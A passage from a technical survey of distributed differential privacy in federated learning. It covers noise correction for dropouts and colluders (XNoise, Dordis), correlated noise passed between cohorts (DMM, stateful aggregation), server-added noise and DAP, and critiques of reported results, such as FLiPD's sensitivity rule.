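Signatures prevent this attack. Each participant signs the current round number and sends the signature with its masked value. When the server announces the dropouts, it must also forward the signatures it received. Each participant checks that the signatures are valid and that the signers are exactly the participants not listed as dropouts. If either check fails, the participant stops and reveals no seeds. The server would have to forge a missing participant's signature to pass them off as present. This defense relies on a registry that ties each signing key to a real participant.

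In the version that Jiang, Wang and Chen build into the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the signed list of survivors that already protects the masks serves this purpose too, with the round number added. (An earlier version left out the number, which would let a server reuse an old signature if the same people survived two rounds.)

This combined protocol also hinders a server that lies about who dropped out, because the same list controls both the noise and the masks. If the server claims that a missing person stayed, the others send pieces of that person's private mask instead of pieces of the key behind the shared masks. The shared masks then remain in the total, and the server can't read it. Running the noise removal as a separate step with its own list removes this protection and leaves only the signatures.

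### Allowing for colluders

Colluders can help the server understate the number of dropouts. A colluder can sign the list, hand over its keys and contribute no useful noise, so the server can always count all t colluders as present.

To allow for them, XNoise multiplies the variance of every component by

k / (k − t).

Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, an early version of the paper that calls the system Hyades, derive this factor from the worst case. Let h be the number of honest survivors. With all the colluders counted as present, the list contains h + t people, so each honest survivor keeps a variance of σ²/(h + t) before the multiplication. The noise that the adversary can't subtract then has a variance of

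σ² · h / (h + t).

The remaining variance is smallest when h is smallest. Participants refuse to continue when the list has fewer than k names, so h is at least k − t, and the remaining variance is at least σ² · (k − t)/k. Multiplying the variance by k/(k − t) raises this minimum to the target, σ².

With 100 colluders and k = 800, the factor in the running example is 800/700, or 1.14. Each person's full share rises from 0.125 to 0.143, as under the n − t − s rule. After the removal, the total has a variance of 114 however many of the 200 allowed dropouts occur. Without the removal, the variance would be 143 when nobody drops out. The surplus for colluders remains after the removal because nobody can count the colluders, so only the surplus for dropouts is taken out.

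Jiang, Wang and Chen expect collusion to be rare, at around 1% of participants, because an attacker would have to control about 20 million devices to reach even 1% of Apple's devices. At that rate, the factor in the running example is only 1.013. The 1% estimate assumes that the server can't rig the selection of participants.

Their privacy theorem lacks a condition that designers need. It requires t to be at least the actual number of colluders, and 2k to exceed n plus that number. The proof counts one noise component for every missing honest person, but there are only s components. If k is low, a malicious server can declare honest people missing until too little noise remains, just as it can when nobody corrects the noise. Signatures don't prevent this, because the server can withhold the ones it received. The guarantee holds if k is at least n − s, or if participants refuse to continue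 once more than s people are missing.

### What dropouts cost in training without a repair

To find out how much the problem matters in practice, Jiang, Wang and Chen trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. They divided each collection among 100 simulated devices and selected 16 devices per round, for 150 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 300 on CIFAR-100. The devices joined and left according to the recorded behaviour of 100 particularly unreliable users in a log of 136,000 phones.

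The planned epsilon for the whole training run was 6. With noise shares of variance σ²/n and no correction for dropouts, the actual epsilon ended at 8.6 on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 on CIFAR-100. One simple remedy tested was to stop training as soon as epsilon reached 6. The others were to assume a fixed dropout rate and enlarge the shares to match, without removing the excess noise afterwards.

| Plan | Final epsilon, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Final epsilon, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
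|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore dropouts | 8.6 | 60.7% | 7.9 | 32.7% |
| Stop when epsilon reaches 6 | 6.0 | 41.0% | 6.0 | 26.5% |
| Assume 20% drop out | 7.2 | 60.7% | 6.4 | 30.4% |
| Assume 50% drop out | 5.1 | 60.3% | 4.6 | 27.5% |
| Assume 80% drop out | 2.3 | 56.3% | 2.1 | 5.9% |

Stopping early loses about a third of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 (the paper's text gives 29% at most, but its chart shows 32%). Assuming a dropout rate works surprisingly well on CIFAR-10, where an assumption of 50% stays within the privacy budget and lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-100 the same assumption lowers accuracy by five points, and an assumption of 80% ruins the model. A designer can't know beforehand which kind of task they have, and this is the main practical argument for removing the surplus noise.

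The argument would be stronger if the comparison included XNoise. Jiang, Wang and Chen never run XNoise on the recorded phone behaviour, and their main tests compare it only with the plan that ignores dropouts. They don't measure how much accuracy it gains over a reasonable guess.

### Accuracy with the repair

The main tests use random dropouts at fixed rates from 0 to 40%, a planned epsilon of 6 and three tasks. The first task is CIFAR-10 again. The second is recognising handwritten characters from FEMNIST, with 1,000 devices, 100 of them selected per round. In the third, 200 devices train a language model to predict the next word in Reddit comments.

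When 40% of the devices dropped out and nobody corrected the noise, epsilon ended at 8.3 for FEMNIST, 8.2 for CIFAR-10 and 8.7 for Reddit. With XNoise it stayed at 6 throughout. These values come from calculating the privacy loss for a given amount of noise, so the 6 confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how well the system resists attacks. The loss without correction is also less certain than these figures suggest, because another chart in the same paper shows an epsilon of about 11.8 for CIFAR-10 at the same budget and dropout rate, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

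The next table gives the results without and with XNoise. For Reddit it shows perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Dropout rate | FEMNIST accuracy, without / with | CIFAR-10 accuracy, without / with | Reddit perplexity, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.3 / 61.4 | 66.5 / 66.3 | 2,169 / 2,142 |
| 10% | 61.4 / 61.4 | 66.7 / 66.9 | 2,158 / 2,179 |
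| 20% | 61.2 / 61.4 | 66.6 / 65.7 | 2,286 / 2,285 |
| 30% | 61.2 / 61.2 | 64.3 / 65.7 | 2,294 / 2,317 |
| 40% | 61.4 / 61.5 | 63.8 / 64.2 | 2,299 / 2,329 |

When people drop out, XNoise leaves more noise in the total than the uncorrected version, but it never lowers accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. In several cases it does better. Jiang, Wang and Chen suggest that a little extra noise keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Chance seems at least as likely, since the differences on CIFAR-10 go in both directions and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs. Even with no dropouts, when both versions contain exactly the same amount of noise, their perplexity on Reddit differs by 27.

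Two features of the tests limit what we can conclude from them about useful, well-protected models. The Reddit model had a perplexity above 2,000, which means it had learned very little and had little accuracy to lose to noise. The tests also set delta to one divided by the number of devices (0.01 for CIFAR-10), while Grining and colleagues want it to be well below that.

### Time and bandwidth

Removing noise takes time because the server has to regenerate every component it subtracts. On FEMNIST with a small network and no dropouts, a training round went from 4.5 to 6.0 minutes. This 34% increase was the largest in the tests. The increase was at most 19% with a dropout rate of 10%, 13% with a rate of 20%, and 12% with a rate of 30%. The extra time falls as more participants drop out because there is less noise left to remove.

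*Dordis* also speeds up training by cutting each device's update into chunks, so that devices can mask one chunk while another travels over the network. This makes rounds up to 2.4 times as fast. Chunking helps about as much without XNoise, so XNoise still adds time. When ResNet-18 was trained on FEMNIST with chunking and no dropouts, a round took 27.9 minutes without XNoise and 32.4 minutes with it.

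Seeds matter for large models because of the amount of data each survivor has to send and receive. The figures are the extra megabytes per round, compared with training without a repair, when nobody drops out.

| Model parameters | Replacing the noise | XNoise, 100 participants | XNoise, 200 participants | XNoise, 300 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 11.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 50 million | 119.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
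| 500 million | 1,192.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 |

Unlike replacement, XNoise doesn't need more data as the model grows. But its data use grows roughly with the square of the number of participants, because each participant splits more seeds among more people. With 300 participants, XNoise needs less data than replacement once the model has more than about 2.3 million parameters. At the same rate of growth, 1,000 participants would need about 60 megabytes each.

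That would make no sense for the running example, where the repair only lowers the standard deviation of one count from 10.9 to 10. Survivors could achieve the same by splitting their noise and sending one small number each. The designer could also leave the extra noise in.

### Failures the tests did not include

In all the main tests, devices drop out after the server selects them but before they send their masked values. No device drops out later, so the extra round that recovers missing seeds was never needed, and its overhead and reliability remain unmeasured. Real phones have plenty of time to drop out at that later stage, since one round with ResNet-18 on FEMNIST took about an hour without chunking, even when no device dropped out.

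The simulated dropouts are also random and occur at a steady rate. Real dropouts can come in waves, for example when a network fails, and a single wave can exceed s even if the average rate is low. They may also depend on the data. If people with old phones drop out more often and write differently from others, the model learns less from them, even when the amount of noise is corrected.

Small groups make it harder to choose s. If 16 devices each drop out independently with a probability of 40%, eight or more leave in over a quarter of all rounds. Protection against a malicious server requires k to be more than half of n, so at least nine devices have to stay, and all those rounds would end without a total. Jiang, Wang and Chen tested only with a server that follows the protocol, so this limit didn't arise, and their tests included no colluders. The defences against colluders and against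 a server that lies about the dropouts rest on the proofs, and they need the additional condition on k when more than s devices drop out.

*Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (2025) presents a later method that uses neither a server nor secure aggregation. Participants exchange noisy messages and cancel most of that noise in later messages, so if someone drops out, some noise that should have been cancelled remains.

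## Keeping noise correct across training rounds

In federated learning, participants release a noisy total in every round, often for thousands of rounds, and the model is the sum of all the updates so far. If every round adds fresh noise, the noise in the model keeps growing. Removing surplus noise within each round, as XNoise does, slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Participants can reduce the noise further by cancelling part of one round's noise in later rounds, but the people who added that noise have usually left by then.

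### Why cancelling earlier noise helps

Suppose the running example repeats every week with 1,000 new people, and the server publishes a running total of the yeses. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the weekly counts, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ the total fresh noise that each week's participants draw. With independent noise of variance 100 per week, the running total has a noise variance of 300 after week 3. The participants could instead subtract half of the previous week's noise:

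- Week 1: x₁ + z₁
- Week 2: x₂ + z₂ − ½z₁
- Week 3: x₃ + z₃ − ½z₂

When the server adds these results up, only half of z₁ and half of z₂ remain.

The cancellation reveals some information about the earlier noise, so each z needs a larger variance. Adding half of week 1's result to week 2's removes z₁ and gives x₂ + ½x₁ + z₂. Adding half of that to week 3's result gives x₃ + ½x₂ + ¼x₁ + z₃. The server in effect gets three results with independent noise, and a person from week 1 affects them by up to 1, ½ and ¼. With Gaussian noise, the variance needed is proportional to the sum of the squares of these effects, which is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 1.3125. Each z therefore needs a variance of 131.25 to protect that person as well as a single release with a variance of 100 would.

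| After week | Independent noise in the running total | Variance | Correlated noise in the running total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ | 100 | z₁ | 131 |
| 2 | z₁ + z₂ | 200 | ½z₁ + z₂ | 164 |
| 3 | z₁ + z₂ + z₃ | 300 | ½z₁ + ½z₂ + z₃ | 197 |

The first total is less accurate than before, but later totals are more accurate, by a growing margin. After 1,000 weeks, independent noise gives the total a standard deviation of 316. Subtracting 97% of the previous week's noise each week reduces this to about 57, even though each z is much larger. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) introduces the subject with a simple family of methods that has one adjustable number. It notes that better-designed correlations reduce the error to a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

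The general method is called the matrix mechanism. It writes the running totals as AX, where X lists the rounds' updates and A is a triangle of ones, and splits A into a product BC. The released totals are

B(CX + Z) = AX + BZ,

where Z lists the independent noise values. In the example, the first column of C is 1, ½, ¼, the effects of a week 1 participant. The last row of B is ½, ½, 1, the fractions of each week's noise left in the final total. A designer looks for a C that makes BZ small without making its own columns large. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) writes the same method as adding the correlated noise C⁻¹Z to the updates.

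### When the people who made the noise are gone

If the server kept the noise z₁ to subtract half of it later, it could subtract all of it and read the exact count for week 1. If the participants kept their own shares of z₁, they would all have to return in week 2, which rarely happens when phones are picked from a population of millions.

A missed cancellation harms only accuracy. If nobody subtracts z₁ in week 2, the final variance is 295 instead of 197, about as bad as with independent noise, and privacy is slightly better than planned.

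Missing fresh noise weakens privacy for both current and earlier participants. Suppose 30% of week 2's noise is missing or known to colluders, and the designer hasn't allowed for it. We can measure protection as the noise variance that would protect participants equally well in a single release. By this measure, protection falls from 105 to 78 for week 2's participants and from 100 to 92 for week 1's. Week 1's participants are affected because z₂ also hid what week 2's result revealed about z₁.

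### Handing the noise from cohort to cohort

In *DMM* (2024), Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou present the distributed matrix mechanism, which uses secret sharing to keep the earlier noise available without anyone ever holding it whole. In each round, the participants (the cohort) do the following:

1. Each participant draws fresh noise and splits both the noise and its update into pieces, one for every member of the cohort. The server forwards the encrypted pieces and announces who has dropped out.
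2. Each remaining member adds up the pieces it received. It now has one piece of the cohort's total noise and one piece of its total update.
3. The member combines these with its pieces of earlier rounds' noise, using the weights in B, and sends the result to the server. With enough of these results, the server can rebuild the noisy total but not the noise or the update separately.
4. The member splits its pieces of the noise once more and sends them to the next cohort.

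If a participant disappears after step 1, the others still hold pieces of its update and its noise, so the total loses neither.

As an example of the handover in step 4, suppose z₁ is 6 and the cohort has hidden it in the line 6 + 2x. Three members hold the points at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 10 and 12. Any two of them could recover the 6, for example as 2 × 8 − 10. The third member drops out. The first hides her 8 in a new line, 8 + 5x, and sends 13, 18 and 23 to the three members of the next cohort. The second hides his 10 in the line 10 − 3x and sends them 7, 4 and 1. Each new member doubles the first number and subtracts the second, which gives 19, 32 and 45. These are points on the line 6 + 13x, so the new cohort holds the same secret on a different line, and nobody has seen the 6. The real protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around. Colluders from different cohorts can't usefully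 combine their pieces, because the pieces lie on different lines.

Handing over secrets one at a time takes n² numbers per secret. Bienstock and colleagues reduce this by hiding k secrets in each curve and handing over k² secrets together. Up to t colluders in a cohort learn nothing, and any t + k members can recover the secrets. Each cohort, and so each handover, can withstand t colluders and s dropouts as long as

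t + s < (1/2 − μ) · n,

where μ is a safety margin and k = 2μn. The cohort then sends 1/(4μ²) numbers per secret in total. With μ = 1/6, the protocol withstands failures by just under a third of the cohort and needs 9 numbers per secret, however large the cohort is. Allowing for 45% failures would take at least 100.

The running example has 300 failures among 1,000 people, which is within the limit of a third, but every round has to stay within that limit. If 10% of a large population collude and another 20% drop out at random, about 1% of cohorts of 1,000 exceed the limit, as do about a quarter of cohorts of 64. Over 2,000 rounds of training with cohorts of 1,000, about 20 rounds would exceed it.

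If a participant hears from fewer than t + k members of the previous cohort, it stops. The old noise then stays in the model permanently, though training could start a new sequence with fresh noise. The pseudocode misstates the t + k test by comparing the threshold with the number of dropouts instead of survivors.

| Failure | Effect on accuracy | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A participant leaves before splitting its noise | Slightly less noise, but its data are missing | Weaker for this cohort and earlier ones |
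| A participant leaves after splitting its noise | None if enough members remain | None |
| Too few members remain for a handover | Nobody can cancel the old noise | None if the others stop |
| Colluders reveal their own noise | None | Weaker for this cohort and earlier ones |
| Colluders collect enough pieces in any one cohort | None | They can rebuild earlier rounds' noise and read those rounds' exact totals |
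| Colluders pass on false pieces | Errors in the model | None, because the errors don't depend on honest people's data |

The handover doesn't replace noise that never arrived. Bienstock and colleagues count the noise of all n participants in their privacy theorem, and mention only in an appendix that dropouts and colluders reduce it. A designer therefore still needs the n − t − s rule. In the three-week example, this rule gives each person's share of the noise a variance of 131.25/700, or about 0.19.

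### Keeping encrypted data at the server

In *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (2024), Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues leave the bulky data with the server in encrypted form and hand over only the key. Each member of a cohort holds a share of one long-lived secret key s, and the shares add up to s. To encrypt a value x, a participant computes

A·s + T·e + x

with its own share in place of s. Here A is a public random matrix (unrelated to the A above), e is a small random error and T is a fixed number. When the server adds up the participants' messages, the key shares add up too, so it gets the encrypted total under the whole key. To open a combination of stored totals, each member of the current cohort sends the matching multiple of its key share, with a small error added to protect the key. The server subtracts these and takes the remainder after division by T.

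Ball and colleagues use this for two versions of correlated noise. The first is a tree like Chan and colleagues', but built over rounds instead of participants, and it stores encrypted noise. The second is more accurate and stores encrypted updates. In the three-week example, week 2's participants would help the server decrypt x₂ + ½x₁ + z₂, and the server would do the remaining subtraction without encryption. Nobody has to keep old noise in this version, but a leaked key would put people's updates at risk.

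For the handover, each member splits its key share among d randomly chosen members of the next cohort. The key stays safe if every honest member sends a piece to at least one other honest member and receives one from an honest member. Ball and colleagues prove that this holds throughout r rounds, except with probability δ, if

d ≥ (ln(1/δ) + ln(2nr)) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the fraction of colluders. With cohorts of 1,000, 1,000 rounds, 10% colluders and a δ of one in a million, d is 32.

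This simple handover fails if even one member drops out, because it needs every key share. Ball and colleagues therefore give each participant a group of chaperones, members of a later cohort who hold pieces of that participant's key share. If the participant drops out, the chaperones help the server rebuild the share. As in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, a private mask stops the server from using the rebuilt share to read a message the participant already sent. The server has to choose cohorts two steps ahead so that everyone knows whom to send pieces to.

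Ball and colleagues enlarge the noise shares to allow for colluders but not for dropouts, so a designer has to add an allowance for dropouts. Their proof also assumes that participants follow the protocol, whereas Bienstock and colleagues allow colluders to send anything.

In an appendix to the first version of *DMM*, Bienstock and colleagues warn against storing masked noise on the server, because a dishonest server could omit some of it or rescale it. If the server could decrypt week 2's result both with and without −½z₁, the difference would reveal z₁. Ball and colleagues' design limits this attack because the participants' messages let the server decrypt only the agreed combination.

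### Accuracy and communication

Bienstock and colleagues compared their correlated noise with Kairouz and colleagues' discrete Gaussian noise, which is drawn afresh in each round. They trained one model to predict the next word in Stack Overflow posts and another to recognise FEMNIST characters, with 40 participants per round and between about 1,000 and 2,000 rounds. At the same epsilon, correlated noise raised accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points on Stack Overflow and about 4 on FEMNIST. The Stack Overflow results were close to those of a trusted server adding correlated noise.

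The comparison favors independent noise because its epsilons include extra privacy from selecting participants secretly at random. But the epsilons for correlated noise are calculated as if all 40 participants' noise counts, so they would be higher with dropouts or colluders. Bienstock and colleagues also mention that Skellam noise did much worse than discrete Gaussian noise in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures, and Agarwal and colleagues had found it as good as Gaussian noise.

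The next table gives each participant's time and data per round for cohorts of 64, with μ = 1/6. The optimal version uses a C chosen to minimise the error, while the tree version uses a simpler C.

| Model | Secure aggregation with independent noise | Handover, tree version | Handover, optimal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 4.1 million parameters | 16.2 MB, 0.06 s | 25.1 MB, 0.41 s | 4,680 MB, 7.7 s |
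| FEMNIST, 1.0 million parameters | 4.1 MB, 0.06 s | 5.7 MB, 0.09 s | 828 MB, 3.3 s |

The tree is the practical choice. The optimal version is only slightly more accurate, and it requires each cohort to pass on the noise of every earlier round. With the tree, a cohort passes on about 11 lists of noise values after 2,000 rounds.

The table seems to understate the total for correlated noise. Its 25.1 MB covers only passing on 11 lists, but each participant also has to split its own noise and update in step 1. By the protocol's formula, this takes 3 numbers per parameter for the noise and another 3 for the update, or about 97 MB for the Stack Overflow model.

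Ball and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 participants and 1,000 rounds, each participant sends the server 34.9 MB per step for 10 million parameters. This is 1.74 times the size of the unencrypted data, and each training round takes two steps. The figure excludes messages between participants, which they say are much smaller. They report no training runs. Bienstock and colleagues expect this protocol to need less communication than their own but more computation.

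### A server that repeats a round

Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) point out in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* that both protocols assume an honestly chosen cohort. A malicious server could run week 2 again with fake participants. It would know their answers and their fresh noise, so it could work out ½z₁ from the result, and from that the exact count for week 1. The real participants of week 2 wouldn't notice, because they took part in a different run.

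To prevent this, Takagi and Hasegawa run the aggregation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. The server could still feed it an old record of the training and make it repeat a round, so a random group of participants checks in each round that the record is current. The others refuse to complete the aggregation without proof of that check. Because the server can't choose the checkers, its chance of getting a false record accepted can be as low as one in 100 million. The extra work for each participant is small and doesn't grow with the number of participants, but everyone has to trust the hardware.

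Other recent work reduces how much old noise a method has to store. *DP-λCGD* (2026) correlates noise while using about as much memory as independent noise, though only for centrally run training. In the distributed protocols, handing over less noise would also reduce how much data participants send. In the three-week example, each cohort needs only the previous week's noise, so it would pass on one list instead of 11. But if a method saves memory by regenerating old noise from a seed, participants can't simply adopt it, because anyone who holds the seed can subtract the noise.

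Google already trains Gboard models with correlated noise, but Ball and colleagues note that Google's server adds the noise, so the privacy guarantee doesn't cover what Google sees. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) still lists distributing correlated noise through standard secure aggregation as an obstacle to strong guarantees at production scale.

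## Having servers or a joint computation make the noise

When participants draw the noise, each of them knows part of it, so the designer has to enlarge every share to make up for what colluders could subtract. If nobody knew any of the noise, colluders would have nothing to subtract, and the total noise in the running example would need a variance of exactly 100, whether 100 or 900 people colluded. Participants would also have no noise to take with them if they dropped out.

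If the participants don't generate the noise, a server can do it. This takes the least work, but people have to trust the server to keep the noise secret. Generating the noise in a joint computation among several parties takes the most work, and the noise never exists in readable form.

### One server that never sees the result

Capano and colleagues describe a semi-trusted server that has access to either the noise or the noisy result, but never both. It draws the noise, encrypts it and sends it to the servers that hold the encrypted total. Those servers add the noise to the total before anyone decrypts it, so they have access to the result but not the noise. The total has a variance of 100, the same as with central noise. Capano and colleagues estimate that sending the encrypted noise lengthens a federated learning training round by about 10%.

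The protection ends if the result becomes public. In the running example, the server that drew the noise could read the noisy count in a newspaper, subtract the noise and get the exact count. The server could promise to delete the noise after use, but nobody can check that it did. This arrangement therefore suits results that stay within a closed group, such as a model that ten hospitals train for their own use.

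Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026) rely on such a server in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*. Homomorphic encryption lets participants train a model while it stays encrypted, and each participant holds one piece of the decryption key. For inspection, the server copies the encrypted model, adds Gaussian noise to the copy and sends it to the participants, who decrypt it together. Training continues from the version without noise, so noise doesn't build up over the rounds.

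They assume that the server doesn't collude and that only participants see the decrypted copies. But they also want to release the final model to the public, and a curious server could then subtract the noise it had added.

They estimate epsilon rather than prove it, by simulating attacks on models trained to recognise handwritten characters, with 100 participants, five of them selected per round. After 500 rounds, the estimate was 4.3 for a noisy copy of the final model, compared with 7.3 when participants added noise to unencrypted updates in every round. The model trained under encryption was also much more accurate. A better attack could raise these estimates. The 4,000 training runs behind them were also done without encryption, because encryption would have made them impractically slow. Yıldırım and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed up to a week to train one image classifier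 under encryption.

### Noise from participants outside the round

A server that colludes could tell the other colluders what noise it added. To prevent this, Yıldırım and colleagues, in an appendix, have the participants send encrypted noise instead, which the server only adds up.

All 100 participants have to supply noise at every inspection, including the 95 who aren't in the current round, because the model also contains what earlier participants contributed. Suppose Ana took part in round 3 and all five participants in round 8 are colluders. If only those five supply noise, they can subtract all of it and see the exact model, which still contains information about Ana's data.

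If everyone has the same amount of data, each of the K participants adds noise with variance

σ² / (K_s · K),

where K_s is the number selected per round. With K = 100 and K_s = 5, each adds σ²/500, and the total is σ²/5. If the server and 99 participants collude, only Ana's σ²/500 is left. That is a hundredth of the planned variance, or a tenth of the standard deviation, so a guarantee based on the full noise would have its epsilon grow roughly tenfold or more.

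The colluders' noise is still a problem because the participants again know their own shares. Keeping full protection against 99 colluders would require shares with 100 times the variance. The appendix reports no experiments.

Participants outside the round must also stay online, because decryption needs every participant's piece of the key and one missing phone would block the inspection. A threshold key, which works with only some of the pieces, would solve that, but the designer would then have to enlarge the noise shares to cover dropouts too.

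### Several servers that each add noise

If the result is going to be public, a designer can use several servers and have each add noise. Participants split their answers into random pieces, one for each server. Take Ana, Ben and Chloe, who answered 1, 0 and 1, with arithmetic that wraps around after 99:

| | Piece for server 1 | Piece for server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (1) | 37 | 64 |
| Ben (0) | 58 | 42 |
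| Chloe (1) | 12 | 89 |
| Sum | 7 | 95 |
| Noise the server adds | +3 | −1 |
| Published | 10 | 94 |

The two published numbers add up to 104, which wraps around to 4. This is the true count of 2 plus total noise of 2. Server 1 can subtract its own noise of +3, but it can't remove the other server's −1.

If every server adds noise with the full target variance σ², one honest server is enough to keep the result private. This requires no extra trust, because participants already rely on one honest server to keep their answers secret. But the total noise from k servers then has k times the target variance. A designer who assumes that at most c servers collude can reduce each server's variance to σ²/(k − c), which is the n − t rule applied to servers.

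| Who adds noise | Failures allowed for | Variance each adds | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 servers | 1 colludes | 100 | 200 | 14.1 |
| 3 servers | 1 colludes | 50 | 150 | 12.2 |
| 3 servers | 2 collude | 100 | 300 | 17.3 |
| 5 servers | 4 collude | 100 | 500 | 22.4 |
| 1,000 participants | 100 collude, 200 drop out | 0.143 | 143 | 11.95 |

In the running example, noise from two servers makes the count less accurate than noise shares from the participants. Servers become the better choice when more than half of the participants might fail, because the servers' noise doesn't depend on the participants. Using servers also simplifies the protocol. Each participant sends one message to each server, and the servers leave out anyone who sends nothing, without having to recover masks or correct noise.

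The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, has been working on a protocol of this kind, the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP). In DAP, many clients send protected reports to a few servers, called aggregators. *Differential Privacy Mechanisms for DAP* (Chen, McMillan and colleagues, 2023) proposed ways to add noise to the protocol. According to *Combining Privacy Preserving Telemetry with Differential Privacy*, a post by Divvi Up, a service that runs such aggregations, the proposal covers noise from clients, aggregators or both, and works out two mechanisms for histograms. The proposal expired in April 2024 without becoming a standard.

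Participants who rely on aggregators to add noise need to know how much the aggregators will add. Thomson (2025) proposed an extension to DAP that ties each report to a fixed amount of privacy budget, so that clients can rely on the aggregators to add the correct amount. If one aggregator adds no noise, the privacy guarantee is not weakened as long as another aggregator is honest and adds the full amount. But an aggregator that adds far too much can ruin the result, and nobody can tell from the total which aggregator did it.

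### FLiPD's two servers

Chandran, Önen and Schneider (2026), in *FLiPD*, apply the idea to federated learning with two servers. They claim that their protocol is secure even when most clients collude with one server, as long as the other server and at least one client are honest. The servers also filter out updates that look like attempts to sabotage the model.

The claim about collusion holds for the noise. Clients know none of it, and the colluding server knows only its own part, so the honest server's noise remains, as central noise would if the adversary knew everyone else's data.

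The servers in fact add more noise than they need for this. Chandran and colleagues use Laplace noise and give each server half of the privacy budget, so each draws noise with scale

2Δ / ε.

FLiPD justifies its rule by saying that the epsilons of two releases add up. But the servers make only one release, which contains both servers' noise. If one server reveals its noise, the other's noise alone gives an epsilon of ε/2, which is twice as strict as promised. A scale of Δ/ε at each server would already give ε. For a count with a target variance of 100, FLiPD's rule gives a total variance of 800 and a standard deviation of 28. If each of the two servers instead added noise with the target variance, the standard deviation would be 14.

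A more serious problem is how the servers set the sensitivity, Δ. For each client, they add up the number of bits in which its update differs from every other client's update. They discard updates whose sum is more than two standard deviations from the average, and set Δ to four times that standard deviation. This limits how much clients' sums can differ, but not how much their updates can, because two clients can have the same sum even if their updates differ in every bit.

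In the running example, if 500 people say yes and 500 say no, everyone disagrees with 500 others. The standard deviation of these counts is zero, so the servers add no noise and publish the exact count. If 400 say yes and 600 say no, the standard deviation is 98, and the servers use a sensitivity of 392 when the true sensitivity is 1. The amount of noise therefore depends on people's answers, and with the even split no finite epsilon describes the protection.

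Chandran and colleagues report 87% accuracy at recognising people's activities from sensor data and 91% on handwritten digits, without any sabotage. They give no epsilon for these results, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate private training with FLiPD would be. A designer could keep the two servers and cap the size of each update in advance. The privacy analysis would also have to cover the filter, because changing one person's update can change whose updates the servers discard.

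Generating the noise takes almost no communication. With 100 clients and 100,000 model parameters, the two servers exchange 7 gigabytes per round, of which the filter accounts for 6.8 and the noise for less than 0.01.

### Choosing noise from a shuffled list

One party could draw a list of candidate noise values and have other parties choose one blindly, so that the total contains just one noise value and nobody knows what it is. The first party encrypts the candidates. The others shuffle the encrypted list so that nobody can trace an entry through the shuffle, then add the top entry to the total. Cryptographers call this oblivious selection. Capano and colleagues cite Drynx, a system whose servers also prove that they shuffled the list correctly.

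The party that drew the candidates can still guess which one was used. For l candidates, Capano and colleagues give a delta proportional to 1/l, so a delta of 0.00001 requires a list on the order of 100,000 encrypted values. The time and data needed grow in proportion to l. That may be acceptable for one count, but a trained model needs a separate noise value for each of its parameters.

Participants can use shorter lists if each blindly picks a noise share from candidates that others drew. The candidates can come directly from other participants or through a server that shuffles them. *SMPAI*, a design published by JPMorgan, likewise gives each participant noise that others generated, without revealing it to that participant.

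To see how much this helps, suppose the colluders drew every candidate on every list. They know all the values but not which ones the participants picked. If the candidates are independent draws with variance v, the choice among l of them leaves, on average, a hidden variance of

v · (1 − 1/l).

Half of the variance stays hidden with two candidates per share, and nine tenths stays hidden with ten. In the running example, lists of ten candidates would keep a variance of 100 hidden if the shares had a total variance of 111, whether 100 or 900 participants colluded. If participants knew their own noise, hiding the same amount from 900 colluders would require a total variance of 1,000.

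Capano and colleagues report that, even with two candidates and all but one participant colluding, the colluders can't infer the remaining person's data. This is a weaker claim than differential privacy, because half of the noise may be too little for the promised epsilon. The calculation above also assumes that the colluders draw their candidates properly. A malicious colluder could fill a list with ten copies of the same number, so that choosing from it would hide nothing. If the server that shuffles the lists also colludes, it can trace the chosen values back to the people who drew them.

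In another version, the participant draws the candidates and the server chooses one. Suppose Ana draws 3, −7 and 12, and the server sends her the selectors 0, 1 and 0 in encrypted form. She multiplies each candidate by its selector and adds the results without decrypting anything, which gives an encrypted −7. Neither of them knows the noise, because Ana can't see which candidate was chosen and the server can't see the candidates. They could work it out by sharing what they know, so this version protects against colluding participants only if the server doesn't collude with them.

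These protocols require a lot of encryption. With n participants and l candidates each, they need about n · l encrypted values for every number in the result. Capano and colleagues found that these protocols are used only in designs that add noise once, to a finished model.

### Flipping coins together

The oldest method for making noise jointly, from a 2006 paper by Dwork and colleagues, is also one of the most ambitious. They consider the simple rule of enlarging every Gaussian share by half, but reject it because of Byzantine participants, who may do anything. One such participant could make the count useless by adding a million to it as supposed noise, and secure aggregation would hide who did it.

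They build the noise from coin flips, since a coin can only have two values. Heads counts as +½ and tails as −½. A variance of 100 takes 400 fair flips, and the resulting binomial noise is very close to Gaussian. No participant can move the total by more than half a person per coin.

The participants must not see each other's coins, and a cheater must not be able to choose the outcome of his own. The protocol therefore works like this:

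1. Each participant picks a secret bit, 0 or 1, and distributes pieces of it to the others with verifiable secret sharing. This form of secret sharing lets the others check that the pieces fit together, and the honest participants can always recover the bit, even if its owner disappears.
2. The participants jointly check that every shared value x satisfies x² = x. Only 0 and 1 do, so nobody can slip in a million.
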